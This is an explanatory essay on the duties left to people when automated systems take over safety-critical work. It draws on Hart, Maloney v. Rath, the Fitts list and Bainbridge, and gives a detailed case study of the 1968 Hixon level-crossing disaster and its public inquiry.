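# The human duties that remain when automated systems take over safety-critical roles

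## Tasks, duties and what changes when a device replaces a person

Automation moves work from people to machines and programs, and some of that work is safety-critical. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) calls a system safety-critical if its failure can, under certain conditions, harm people or the environment. Railways, airlines, shipping companies, hospitals and carmakers have all used devices to replace people whose job was partly to keep others safe.

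A device that replaces a person takes over the part of the job that an engineer could describe exactly. The person usually had other obligations too, some in a rule book and some never written down. A residual duty is an obligation that came with the old role and that the new device does not discharge. It may stay with the same person, pass to somebody else (who may not know it) or lapse, and often nobody learns which has happened until there is a failure or an emergency. The ideas that help explain this, many of them older than the personal computer, come from accident law, philosophy and human factors, the branch of engineering psychology that studies how people work with machines.

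### A caretaker and a lock

A school caretaker locks up at six every evening. "Caretaker" is her role, meaning her position and everything that comes with it. Turning the key in each outside door at six is a task, because one can write down what starts it, what she does and what the result should be. Making sure that nobody is still inside when the doors lock is a duty, because she is responsible for it whoever does the checking. She can ask a teacher to check the upper corridor, but if the teacher forgets, the caretaker still has to answer to the head.

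Now suppose the school fits electronic locks on a timer. The timer does the locking better than the caretaker did, because it is never late and never misses a day. But on her round she also found the child whose lift home had not come, smelled gas from a tap left on in the science room, and told the head about the broken window. The specification for the locks included none of these duties. If the school then cuts the evening shift, it needs to give each of them to someone else or decide that it can do without them. A head who thinks of the purchase as "replacing the caretaker" will probably not notice that there is a decision to make.

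### Four senses of "responsible"

People will disagree about who is responsible for the building after the change, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four of them in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using a story about a drunken sea captain. Karin Boxer quotes the story and analyses it in detail in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

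The captain in Hart's example was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role-responsibility, the duties that come with a position. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility because his actions helped cause the loss. The doctors thought he was sane and so responsible for his actions. This is capacity-responsibility, meaning he could understand and control what he was doing. The courts held him responsible for his negligence and for the deaths, and Hart adds that he was morally responsible for them as well. Both are liability-responsibility, the sense in which a person has to take the punishment, pay the damages or bear the blame. The captain himself always said that the winter storms were responsible. Boxer notes that this is a correct use of the causal sense, since weather, animals and objects can all be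 causes.

Hart used "role" loosely. Two friends on a climbing trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps have each taken on a role-responsibility. But he did not think that every order creates one. If an officer tells a soldier to pick up a piece of litter, nobody would call the litter the soldier's responsibility. Hart admitted he was guessing, but he thought the word "responsibility" belongs to fairly complex duties that need care and attention over a long period. This is close to the difference between the timer and the caretaker. The timer carries out something like the soldier's order every evening without fail, whereas the caretaker had a whole area she was supposed to look after.

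In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) divide role-responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and argue that an AI system can have only tasks. It cannot have legal duties because no legal system treats it as a person, and it cannot have moral duties because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Some people dispute the moral claim for advanced AI, but it is hard to see grounds for disputing it for a door lock, a crossing barrier or an autopilot. If the argument is right, a duty still belongs to a person or organisation even when a device does everything the duty requires.

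They also offer a useful definition of a cause, which is any necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the accident. The definition is deliberately broad. It lets an investigator list many causes (a designer's choice, a worn part, a driver's reaction) without first settling which mattered most, and it separates the question of what happened from the question of whom to blame.

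### Maloney v. Rath: handing over the work and keeping the duty

All four senses applied to Hart's captain, but they did not all apply to one person in a collision at a Californian traffic signal in the 1960s. Kathleen Maloney had stopped in a left-turn lane to wait for the light. Ramona Rath pulled in behind her and pressed the brake pedal, but the brakes failed. A mechanic had overhauled them about three months before and installed a hydraulic hose badly, so it rubbed against the right front wheel and burst. Rath had no warning. Two weeks before the accident, the same mechanic had the car in again to inspect and repair it after another collision, but he did nothing to the brakes.

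In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), Chief Justice Traynor, writing for the Supreme Court of California, accepted that Rath, whose brakes had failed, had not been careless, because only a mechanic could have spotted the defect. He also refused to make drivers strictly liable for failed brakes, that is, liable even when nobody was at fault. He reasoned that few accidents are as simple as this one. If a car's brakes and brake lights both failed, and the driver behind could have stopped had the lights worked, it would be unclear who was strictly liable to whom. He thought that announcing strict liability without working out such cases would throw the settlement of claims into confusion, so he left any such scheme to the legislature.

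Rath still lost. California's Vehicle Code required drivers to keep their brakes in good working order, and the court held that the duty to take reasonable care over this was non-delegable. She could pay someone else to do the work, but if he did it negligently, she was liable as though she had done it herself. The court sent the case back for a trial only on damages, with one judge dissenting.

Traynor gave several reasons for leaving the duty with the car's owner. She benefits most from the car. She chooses the mechanic, can insist on one who has money, and can demand that he reimburse her. Liability insurance is properly part of the cost of her driving. Careful brake maintenance also matters a great deal to the public.

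So Rath had the role-responsibility and the legal liability, but almost no moral blame. The mechanic's bad work was a cause of the crash, and by Porter and colleagues' test, Rath's driving was too. That much applies quite well to automation, where a person or company can hand over all of the work and still have the full duty.

The rule carries over less well to devices partly because it requires somebody to have been negligent. In the brake-failure case reported directly after Maloney's, the Supreme Court of California held that the owner should have the chance to prove that the defect was there before he bought the car and that no reasonable inspection would have found it afterwards. If he could prove this, neither he nor his mechanics had been negligent, and he had not breached the duty. If a device replaces the mechanic, an injured person would presumably have to find a careless human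 behind it under this rule, perhaps a designer or an installer.

The other difficulty is that the doctrine settles who pays but does not ensure that anyone inspects the hose. Rath was liable for a defect she could not have found, and Traynor thought this fair because she benefited, chose the mechanic and could insure. Those reasons mostly do not apply to an employee at a console, who did not choose the supplier and does not own the system. Ryan and colleagues, borrowing a term from earlier work, call such an operator a "liability sink", a person who takes the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand.

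### The Fitts list and the argument over substitution

Engineers have mostly asked who should do the work, rather than who is legally responsible for it. Their best-known answer dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited an 84-page report on air navigation and traffic control for the National Research Council in Washington. One chapter included a list comparing people with the machines of the day, and that list has outlasted nearly everything else in the report. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces its eleven entries, which are roughly as follows:

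| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
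| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Engineers took the list literally, as a rule to automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. Fitts and his co-authors had been more cautious. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might do later, and they knew that cost, training and the upkeep of skills would matter too. According to a 1997 review cited by de Winter and Dodou, the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for dividing work between people and machines.

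The objection that bears most on residual duties is that the list treats automation as substitution, as if a machine could take over one task and leave the rest of a person's job unchanged. Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that this never happens (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They say automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They want designers to ask how people and machines can get along together instead of who does what. In a later book, Dekker wrote that using a computer's strength does not remove a human weakness but creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones.

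When a timer takes over locking the school's doors, the caretaker may well gain a duty that could not be predicted by subtracting locking from her old job. The school may keep her on call, with a phone that buzzes when a door fails to latch, and she must then judge from home whether a bolt has jammed or a child is holding the door open. This takes a new and harder skill, and she now spends fewer evenings in the building where she could learn it.

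De Winter and Dodou defend the list, mostly by giving it a different purpose. They treat it as a scientific theory of how engineers actually divide work between people and machines, and judge it on plausibility, simplicity, generality and similar criteria. It does well by that standard. Across aviation, robotics and cars, they argue, designers automate routine work and leave diagnosis and planning to people, much as the list would predict. They also make the fair complaint that the critics' talk of teamwork and partnership doesn't help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function, and is too vague for almost any observation to count against it. They answer the charge of naive substitution by saying that the list is full of abilities its authors thought only people had.

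De Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers and that not all eleven of Fitts's statements still held. The list of things people do better than machines has shrunk considerably since then. Fitts himself had come to doubt the effort by 1962, when he called it "trivial and somewhat misleading". A theory can also correctly describe how engineers divide work without showing that they divide it well. Dekker and Woods seem to give the better account of what happens to the person after a device takes over.

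Neither side says much about duties, though. The 1951 report looked for a general answer to the problem of "dividing responsibility between men and machines", but it divided abilities rather than duties. Knowing whether a person or a machine is better at spotting a faint light doesn't settle who must make sure that somebody is looking.

### Latour's speed bump

Dekker and Woods were writing about the person who works with the machine, but a device can also change what is expected of the people it acts on. The French sociologist Bruno Latour gives an example in *Pandora's Hope* (1999). A university wants drivers to slow down on campus. It could use a sign or a guard to ask them to slow down so that they don't hit a student, but it builds a speed bump instead. Drivers still slow down, now to protect their car's suspension, and someone watching from the kerb would see no difference in their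 behaviour.

Latour uses the term "delegation" for handing a person's task to a device, as when a speed bump replaces a guard who slows traffic to protect students. He thought people were still involved, because the wishes of engineers, administrators and lawmakers are built into the concrete. He was interested in how the goal changes when drivers slow down to protect their cars instead of the students. A driver who slows for the sake of the car may speed up again between bumps, where students also cross. The bump also slows an ambulance on a call, which a guard would have waved through. Most of the time these differences don't matter, and the bump is better value than the guard because it works at night and can't be persuaded to make exceptions. But it fulfills the guard's duty to protect students only as far as the risk of damage to a car can.

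### Bainbridge's leftovers

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied operators in process plants such as chemical works. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to get rid of him, yet still leave him every task they cannot think how to automate. These make up "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and often nobody has given much thought to helping the operator do them. If designers followed the Fitts list, the person's share of the work would at least have a rationale, since it would consist of what people do well.

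"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) identifies two tasks that automation leaves to the human operator. The operator must monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor an automated system well. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A worse problem is that no person can check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more variables than a person can. The operator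 can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear on what basis he should do so if human judgment was not good enough to make the decision.

An operator who has to take over is the fallback, the person or system that must act when the automation fails or reaches its limits. Bainbridge pointed out that manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent his time watching may make the process swing to either side of its target. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who controlled by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must act at once doesn't have that time. Because he takes over when something is already wrong, he needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Later accidents in a cockpit and a test car provide evidence of how people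 handle this in practice.

She also observed that the first people to monitor an automated plant are its former manual operators, who still have the old skills, but that their successors never acquire them. A system that almost never fails may therefore need the most spending on training, even if the company automated to save on staff.

The paper is five pages long and reports no experiment of Bainbridge's own. "Impossible" is a strong word to base on laboratory studies of people watching displays, and some real monitoring jobs are more eventful. Her argument does not depend on the exact half-hour, however. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), an essay on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's website, still starts from her point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be no use when the time came to take over. De Winter and Dodou's complaint is about credit.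 The Fitts report had already advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and step in when they broke down, and had warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of his skill at flying by hand. If anything, this strengthens Bainbridge's point, because designers had the warning before most of the systems existed.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, practise on a simulator. She also suggested that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a good automatic controller can hide a fault by correcting for it until the fault is too big to correct. These remedies concern how to keep the process running or shut it down, and her subject does not include other people who are nearby when it stops.

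### Safe for the machine

One way to avoid the takeover problem is to design the machine to enter a safe state, usually a stop, when it fails. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Her example of a case where it is neither was an aircraft in the air, which a person or an automatic system must first stabilise. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

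Everyone can see that an aircraft must not simply stop, but the problem is harder to see with machines that can. Stopping ends the danger that a machine creates by running, but not the other dangers around it. A lift that halts between floors with its brakes on has reached its safe state, but if a passenger inside has chest pains, the stop has made things worse for him. Hospital infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a patient's vein, commonly stop when they detect air in the tube. This protects the patient from the air but also cuts off a drug that he may need minute by minute.

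Makers of electronic locks have had to address this openly, because they sell two types. A "fail-secure" lock stays locked when the power goes out, which protects the contents of the building, while a "fail-safe" lock opens, which protects the people inside. The school has to choose one type for each door, a choice the caretaker never had to make because she could let the child out and then lock up.

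So designers should always ask whom a safe state is safe for, and for how long. A designer who has thought only about the machine's hazards will consider only whether the machine is safe. A lift attendant would have talked to the sick passenger and sent for a doctor. This is not taking over in Bainbridge's sense, because the attendant would have been looking after someone the stopped lift had put in difficulty rather than running the lift.

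### Five kinds of residual duty

The duties that remain with people differ a good deal between rail, air, road, sea and medicine. The five headings below are a working classification for comparing them and have no standing in law or in any engineering standard. "Operating limits" are the conditions in which a device is designed to work.

| Residual duty | What it covers | In the caretaker's case |
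|---|---|---|
| Preparing and inspecting | Getting the device and its surroundings fit for use, and keeping them so | Testing that every bolt latches; clearing the fire exit |
| Watching | Noticing that the device has failed, or that events have gone outside its operating limits | Seeing the wedged door; smelling the gas |
| Taking over | Doing the device's task when it cannot | Locking up by hand in a power cut |
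| Protecting people after a failure | Looking after anyone whom the failure, or the stop that follows it, has put at risk | Getting a locked-in child out and safely home |
| Reporting and answering | Telling those who need to know, and accounting afterwards for what happened | Telling the head about the lock; facing the parents |

The five duties overlap. Smelling gas could count as inspecting or watching, and the choice matters little. The literature covers the duties unevenly. Bainbridge wrote about watching and taking over, while *Maloney v. Rath* covers inspecting and answering for a bad inspection. Both barely cover protecting people after a failure, although this may be the duty that matters most to a passenger in a stopped lift.

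### Where the duties go

After the change, each of these duties falls to the device, another trained person, a member of the public, or no one.

A designer can extend the device, for example by adding motion sensors that keep the school doors unlocked while anyone is moving inside. If Porter and colleagues are right, the sensors take on one more task, and some person or organisation still has to answer for whether they work. The sensors also cover only the situations the designer thought of, so the doors could still lock with a child asleep on a bench inside.

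The school might hire a security firm, where a trained guard watches the building by camera. Porter and colleagues offer tests for whether such an assignment is proper. The responsibility should be clearly stated, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a failure is expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. Assigning one guard to watch forty schools fails the same test, though on most evenings nobody will find out that he could not have performed the duty.

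Duties can also fall to a member of the public, here the parent at the gate or the cleaner who happens to be in late. Similarly, when automatic barriers replaced level-crossing keepers, some of the keepers' work passed to drivers. Hart's climbers agreed on who would carry the maps, but a passer-by has usually agreed to nothing and had no training, and may not know that there was ever a caretaker.

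The duty may also go to no one. Drawing on earlier research, Ryan and colleagues list three ways a role-responsibility can fail: nobody assigns it, two parties both hold it, or nobody tells the person who has it. Any of these can leave nobody in the corridor at six o'clock. Even when two people share the duty, each can assume that the other has seen to it. Some duties can lapse without loss. If the school used to make sure that the caretaker got home safely after working alone, it need not do that for a timer. Munch, whom Ryan and colleagues cite, goes further and suggests that a gap in responsibility may be welcome, since it spares individuals unfair blame and the burden of deciding. Ryan and colleagues reject this as a reason to leave the gap open. They explain that their aim is not to punish anyone, and that unclear roles leave people exposed to undeserved blame and make it harder to learn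 from what went wrong.

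## Automatic barriers in place of crossing keepers and the Hixon collision of 1968

From 1845 British law required gates and a keeper at every public level crossing, where a road crosses the railway at ground level. In 1961 British Railways, the state-owned operator, began replacing keepers with barriers that trains set off. On 6 January 1968 the barriers at one of the new crossings, at Hixon in Staffordshire, worked as designed, but an express hit a lorry carrying a 120-ton transformer and eleven people died.

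The government asked a barrister, Edward Brian Gibbens, to hold a public inquiry. He heard 63 witnesses, from the lorry's crew to senior civil servants, and published his findings in the Ministry of Transport's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the Accident at Hixon Level Crossing* (1968). He asked them all much the same question about what they knew of the crossing and whom they had told, so readers can trace a single duty from one person to the next and see where it lapsed.

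### What the keeper did

When a train was due, the keeper shut the gates across the road, went back to his apparatus and set the signals to let the train through. He had to finish before the train reached the last point where it could stop short of the crossing. At most busy crossings, an interlocking mechanism held the signals at danger until he had shut the gates. If a lorry was stuck on the rails, the signals stayed at danger and the train stopped.

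Some crossings never had this protection. In 1966, 514 gated crossings had no interlocking, so the keeper shut the gates when a bell rang for an approaching train. If something then went wrong, he could only wave a hand signal at the driver. Gibbens said people had grown up believing that signals protected every crossing.

The keeper also dealt with unusually heavy vehicles. Under Rule 107 of the railway rule book, staff could not let a traction engine or a heavy load cross when they could see a train or knew that one was approaching. Where the crossing had a telephone, the keeper had to ring the signalman for permission first. Nobody made this call at Hixon, where it had once been the job of railway staff.

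### Twenty-four seconds

The new barriers were light, striped arms that blocked only the left-hand half of the road. Gibbens thought them about as much of an obstacle to a motor vehicle as a policeman's arm. Unlike Latour's speed bump, which could damage a car, a half-barrier was in effect a signal that drivers had to choose to obey.

An approaching train triggered the equipment by running over a treadle beside the track. Red lights flashed and bells rang for about eight seconds, the barriers took another eight to come down, and the fastest train allowed on the line arrived eight seconds after that. The warning was longer for slower trains, up to 64 seconds.

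The equipment was not connected to the railway signals. A fast train cannot stop in 24 seconds, so the treadle had to be closer to the crossing than any signal that could have halted the train. Once the lights began to flash, neither the signalman nor anyone at the crossing could stop the train in time to prevent a collision.

Engineers had chosen the short warning deliberately. J. H. Fraser, the chief signal engineer of the body that then ran the railways, told a committee of MPs in 1957 that it would teach the public there was "no chance of beating the thing". He thought that if the barriers waited for the signals, people would get impatient and drive round them. The ministry still held this view in 1968, when it wrote that "the formidable onset of the train" reinforced the lights. In effect, the system relied partly on people's fear of the train to keep them off the line, which had been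 part of the keeper's job.

If the power or the mechanism failed, the barriers fell and stayed down, which was their safe state. If the barriers stayed down for more than three minutes, an alarm sounded in the nearest signal box. The signalman then had to caution every train heading for the crossing, call out an attendant to act as keeper, send for repairmen and tell the police.

Until the attendant came, a driver stuck at a lowered barrier could ring the signalman, but the signalman could tell him only how long it would be before the next train. The signalman's instructions forbade him to tell the driver to cross or to give any other advice, understandably, since he was in a box some distance away and could not see the road. The driver therefore had to decide what to do, although he knew less about the trains than the signalman did.

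Automatic crossings rarely failed dangerously. Between 1964 and 1967, as their number grew from 15 to 205, the railway recorded 19 cases in which a crossing gave no warning. Faulty equipment caused seven of these, and rusty rails another seven. The Hixon collision did not result from a failure of this kind.

### How the road user became responsible for the train

The idea of automatic barriers came from a working party of ministry and railway officials, led by Colonel D. McMullen, that toured France, Holland and Belgium in 1956. Keepers had become expensive and hard to recruit, and traffic was queuing at the gates. Safety was not the motive. Before the tour, the chief inspecting officer of railways wrote to McMullen that if it were only a question of safety, they would be content to leave things as they were.

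In its 1957 report, the working party called for "a fundamental change in outlook" about the purpose of protection at crossings. A wooden gate had stopped a horse and cart, but a lorry could smash through it, so the gate was now useful mainly because it was easy to see, and a light barrier could be just as visible. The working party added that if Britain adopted half-barriers, everyone must accept that "it is the responsibility of the individual to protect himself" from the railway, as he already did from traffic.

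Eleven years later Gibbens described the result in stronger terms. He wrote in paragraph 44 that the road user at an automatic crossing carried "the entire responsibility" for preventing collisions, and for the safety of trains as well. Motorists now had to protect not only their own cars but also trains with 300 people on board, which had been the job of a trained railway employee who controlled signals. An ordinary driver does both by stopping at the lights, so the added responsibility rarely makes a difference. It matters when a vehicle is so slow that it can start across before the lights flash and still be on the rails when the train arrives.

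Few road users knew that this responsibility had passed to them from the railway. Gibbens found nothing in the papers sent to the police to suggest that it had. The ministry's publicity aimed to "create a climate of acceptance", and its officials worried that a big national campaign would make the crossings seem dangerous. Paragraph 58 of the Highway Code, the official handbook for road users, dated from 1959 and said that the barriers would fall "just before a train reaches the crossing", without giving the number of seconds. Hixon's barriers came into use in April 1967, after the ministry had withdrawn its short television film in January and before a replacement was ready in October.

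The Dutch did this better by putting a pamphlet through every letterbox near a new crossing. It gave the sequence in seconds, with the train arriving about 27 seconds after the lights came on.

### The collision

Robert Wynn and Sons, one of Britain's two largest heavy hauliers, was moving the transformer seven miles from the English Electric works in Stafford to a depot on an old airfield. The transporter had a tractor at each end and a crew of five. It was 148 feet long and weighed 162 tons loaded. Two policemen in a patrol car escorted it. Neither the policemen nor the crew had been to Hixon before.

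B. H. Groves, the leading driver, had worked for Wynn's for 20 years. A sign before the crossing gave the headroom under the electric cables as 16 feet 6 inches, and his load was three inches higher than that. He could have stopped and lowered it, but he slowed from about four miles an hour to two so that his crew could walk alongside and judge the gap by eye.

The farther rail was 30 feet from the nearer barrier. To get clear, the transporter had to travel that distance plus its own length, a total of 178 feet. This would take about 61 seconds at two miles an hour and 30 seconds at four, but the crossing gave only 24 seconds' warning. Gibbens put the lowest safe speed at six miles an hour, which allows a small margin over the roughly five miles an hour needed to get clear in that time.

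At the line's limit of 85 miles an hour, a 400-ton train needed 1,520 yards to stop. The express weighed 491 tons and was travelling at about 75 miles an hour. The treadles that triggered the warning were only 1,000 yards from the crossing, and a bend hid the crossing from the driver until he was about 400 yards away. By the time anything warned Groves, the express could no longer stop in time, and its driver did not yet know that he needed to.

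Six other abnormal loads from English Electric had used the crossing in the previous two months without trouble, but this was weak evidence that it was safe for them. About 26 trains a day passed through Hixon. If they were evenly spread, a vehicle as long and slow as this one, setting off with no lights flashing, had roughly a one in 90 chance of meeting a train.

The lights came on when most of the transporter was across both tracks, and a barrier came down on top of the load. Groves accelerated, and so did A. L. Illsley in the rear tractor, although this took him into the path of the train. Because they accelerated, the express hit only the last seven or eight feet of the transformer, and all five crew members escaped injury. The collision killed three railwaymen in the locomotive and eight passengers, and injured 45 other people.

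The train still had a guard, W. C. Final, who carried out the duty of protecting people after a failure. He ran a mile back up the line, laying detonators to warn any following train, and found a working telephone. Then he ran back past the wreck and did the same for a mile on the other side. The signalmen set their signals to danger, but they had no direct line to the police. The first ambulance arrived within 20 minutes because the police escort happened to be there with a radio. Gibbens thought signalmen should be able to reach the emergency services themselves.

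### Who knew about the telephone

To deal with the problem of slow vehicles, British Railways put a telephone to the signal box in each new barrier post from 1965 and gradually added them to older crossings. When a driver rang, the signalman's written instructions required him to ask how long the driver needed, refuse permission if he had already cleared a train towards the crossing, and ask the driver to ring again from the far side. If no second call came, he had to stop the next train on each line and send it forward with a warning. Gibbens concluded that the collision would not have happened if anyone had rung the signal box on 6 January.

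The railway's part of the procedure was complete, but the rest depended on a lorry driver knowing that he had to phone the signalman. The obvious way for him to learn this was from a notice beside the track, about 14 inches by 30, which read "In emergency or before crossing with exceptional or heavy loads or cattle phone signalman".

The railway had copied the notice's wording from little-used crossings where people with farm machinery phoned to have the gates opened. The ministry's traffic engineers then enlarged the first two words and the last two, so that a driver in a hurry would see "In emergency ... phone signalman". Drivers who had no emergency had no reason to read further. The sign was a railway notice rather than a legal traffic sign, and the police and Groves were not looking for a railway notice.

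Witnesses disagreed about whether the notice had faced the road. Pictures taken by an amateur photographer in December settled the matter. An RAF analyst used them to work out that the notice stood at an angle of about 26 degrees. Gibbens decided that the angle mattered less than the newspapers supposed, because Groves was not worried about trains and, in Gibbens's view, would not have obeyed the notice even if he had read it.

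Groves knew that the crossing was automatic and that trains triggered it. He wasn't worried because he assumed "there must be something in the mechanism to put the signal at stop" while his load was on the rails. He was describing the old crossing, and believed that the equipment had taken over all of the keeper's duties when it had taken over only the warning. His mate, who by law was there to warn him of dangers, didn't think that looking out for notices was part of his job.

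Their employers had less excuse, because in November 1966 another Wynn's driver, James Horton, had grounded a low-loader on the automatic crossing at Leominster. A railwayman told him he couldn't park there, and Horton asked him to stop the next train. It was already too close, and Horton got the lorry clear just as the express passed behind him. The firm then wrote to British Railways and correctly pointed out that trains set off the lights only seconds before they arrived, when nobody could stop them.

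A senior railway manager replied that vehicles must not become immobile on crossings and that "the hazard was of your firm's making". If there had been an accident, he added, the main question for an inquiry would have been why the lorry was on the line. He did not mention the telephone. Gibbens called the letter remarkable for its "arrogance and lack of insight", and thought a sentence about the telephone would in all probability have prevented the Hixon disaster. The directors were annoyed by the tone and let the matter drop. They told their drivers nothing, not even about the risk of stalling, which they now understood.

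British Railways had known since 1964 that slow vehicles were a special problem, partly because some of its officials remembered Rule 107. It treated the notice and the telephone as the solution. It never sent a leaflet to Wynn's or to Pickfords, the other big heavy haulier, and never asked its signalmen whether anybody was telephoning. Hardly anybody was, except to report faults. Until the end of 1966, its leaflets asked drivers of loads "which might stall" to telephone, and a driver who expected to keep moving would not think the request applied to him.

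English Electric's transport manager drove over the crossing almost every week. He checked the height of the wires when the line was electrified, but he never looked into how the new barriers worked, and he mentioned the crossing to Groves only as a landmark.

The ministry had sent every police force its technical requirements for automatic crossings, but the provision about telephones was in paragraph 18, on the sixth page. The Chief Constable of Staffordshire read the covering letter and an explanatory note, which left out the telephone, and assumed the rest was meant for railway engineers. He passed the material on "for the information of all ranks". One of the two escorting constables had answered a test question about these crossings correctly in 1964 but had forgotten it by 1968. Gibbens observed that the police knew less about the barriers than local schoolchildren, who had been given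 lectures and shown a film.

At the ministry, the Railway Inspectorate knew how the barriers worked, and a bridges division knew about giant loads because it approved their routes. In 1966 the routeing staff considered warning hauliers about automatic crossings but decided that the hazard was self-evident, like traffic lights at a crossroads. C. P. Scott-Malden, the civil servant in charge of railways, told the inquiry that the two pieces of knowledge "had to come together in one person's mind", and they never had. This explanation is partly fair, but it makes the failure sound like bad luck. The ministry had created a new duty for lorry drivers, and no official had the job of checking that drivers knew about it.

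The working parties could also have found the problem abroad. French rules required advance arrangements with the railway for any vehicle that was longer than 18 metres or could not clear a crossing in ten seconds, and Dutch hauliers made similar arrangements voluntarily. Gibbens found that the British visitors had asked about difficulties with bicycles but not with any other kind of traffic.

By then the railway had also lost the knowledge of its attendant at Hixon, whom it kept until July 1967. Gibbens noted that the railway could have learned about heavy traffic to the airfield simply by asking. Knowing what used the road was presumably not one of the keeper's formal duties, but he would almost certainly have learned it on the job.

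### Who was to blame

Gibbens thought that Groves had not been thinking about what he was doing, and that an experienced driver should never have risked getting stuck under the wires. But he described the men at the scene as mainly victims of failures "at more responsible levels". He judged the main factor to be the failure of Wynn's directors, who had been warned at Leominster. He also criticised the Chief Constable for failing to instruct his officers, and British Railways for its letter and for not informing hauliers. He said the ministry was wrong to leave the crossings out of its route warnings, because their dangers were invisible and, like the strength of a bridge, needed special knowledge to detect.

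The minister, Richard Marsh, put the driver first when he summarised the findings for MPs on 25 July. According to Hansard (1968), the official record of Parliament, he said that the immediate cause was the driver's failure to obey the notice, and that "a measure of responsibility" also fell on the others. He accepted his ministry's share. Both accounts are defensible, since an immediate cause need not be the most blameworthy one. But the driver's failure alone does not adequately explain what went wrong.

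Porter and colleagues' tests for a proper assignment of responsibility are more helpful here. The telephone duty was easily achievable, because Groves only had to stop and pick up a telephone, but nobody had stated it clearly to him. Gibbens made the same point about the ministry and the railway, writing that once they had decided to transfer responsibility to the public, "it behoved them to make sure that the public knew of that change".

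### The case for the barriers

Despite this, Gibbens did not think Britain should bring back the keepers. A passenger train kept the old gates shut for three or four minutes on average, and a freight train for five or six. The ministry calculated that road users at Hensall in Yorkshire lost 78 vehicle-hours a day at the manned gates and would lose about three and a half with automatic barriers. Each conversion cost at least £7,850 and saved the railway between £900 and £3,500 a year, so it paid for itself in two to nine years. Motoring organisations, the hauliers' association and many local councils wanted more automatic barriers.

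The evidence for the safety of automatic crossings was weaker than their supporters claimed. Officials believed that these crossings were at least as safe as manned ones. Between 1964 and 1967 an average of 23 people a year died at about 3,300 automatic crossings in seven European countries, including Britain. Over a slightly longer period, eight a year died at Britain's manned crossings, of which there were about 3,400 on average. The automatic crossings had almost three times as many deaths per crossing. The comparison is crude, because some of the continental crossings were much busier, and nobody had figures for deaths per user. Colin Buchanan, a professor of transport who supported the barriers, suspected that a manned crossing with signals might have "got the edge" on that measure.

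Gibbens concluded that the barriers were "reasonably safe" and worth keeping with improvements, which seems right on this evidence. Money spent on crossings could not be spent on roads, where more than 7,000 people a year were dying. But he thought the designers had concentrated on the wrong driver. They kept the cycle short to deter the "zig-zagger", who swerves round a lowered barrier, and did not work out how long the slowest lawful vehicle would need to cross.

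### Changes after Hixon

Three days after the collision, Wynn's began marking its drivers' routes with an explicit instruction to telephone the signal box before using any automatic crossing. The ministry made the call a condition of every special order for an abnormal load, wrote to hauliers, and had the Home Office write to chief constables. Gibbens considered giving the duty to police escorts but decided against it, partly because an escort might be far ahead or called away, and "there should never be any doubt as to whose duty it is". He wanted the rule to cover any vehicle that could not cross at ten miles an hour. He also wanted a large, legally binding sign well before the rails and a separate notice for emergencies.

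He also recommended lengthening the warning from 24 to 32 seconds, adding an amber light, and changing how crossings operated when two trains came close together. At the time, the barriers could rise after one train and begin to fall again almost immediately, with as little as 18 seconds before the next train. This happened in April 1968 at Beckingham, near the Lincolnshire border, during a break in the inquiry's hearings. A driver who had just set off stalled and could not restart his engine, and he and his passengers died.

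Marsh accepted the main recommendations and promised MPs that attendants would stay at the crossings that still had them until engineers had changed the second-train timing. According to a written answer in Hansard (1968), engineers had made the change at 23 crossings by 13 November and expected to reach more than half of the crossings by the middle of 1969. The longer warning was to follow at all but the most complex sites by the end of that year.

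Gibbens rejected the one change that would have restored the keeper's check that the line was clear. Engineers could bury wire loops in the road to detect a stationary vehicle and hold the signals at danger. But the check had to happen early enough for a train to stop, so a fast train would close the road for at least 84 seconds instead of 35, and a slow one for nearly four minutes. The cost of a crossing would rise to about £30,000. Granville Berry, one of his two technical assessors, disagreed. He wanted the government to pursue detection and adopt it once a method was proven, and meanwhile to convert manned crossings only where this would not remove an interlocking.

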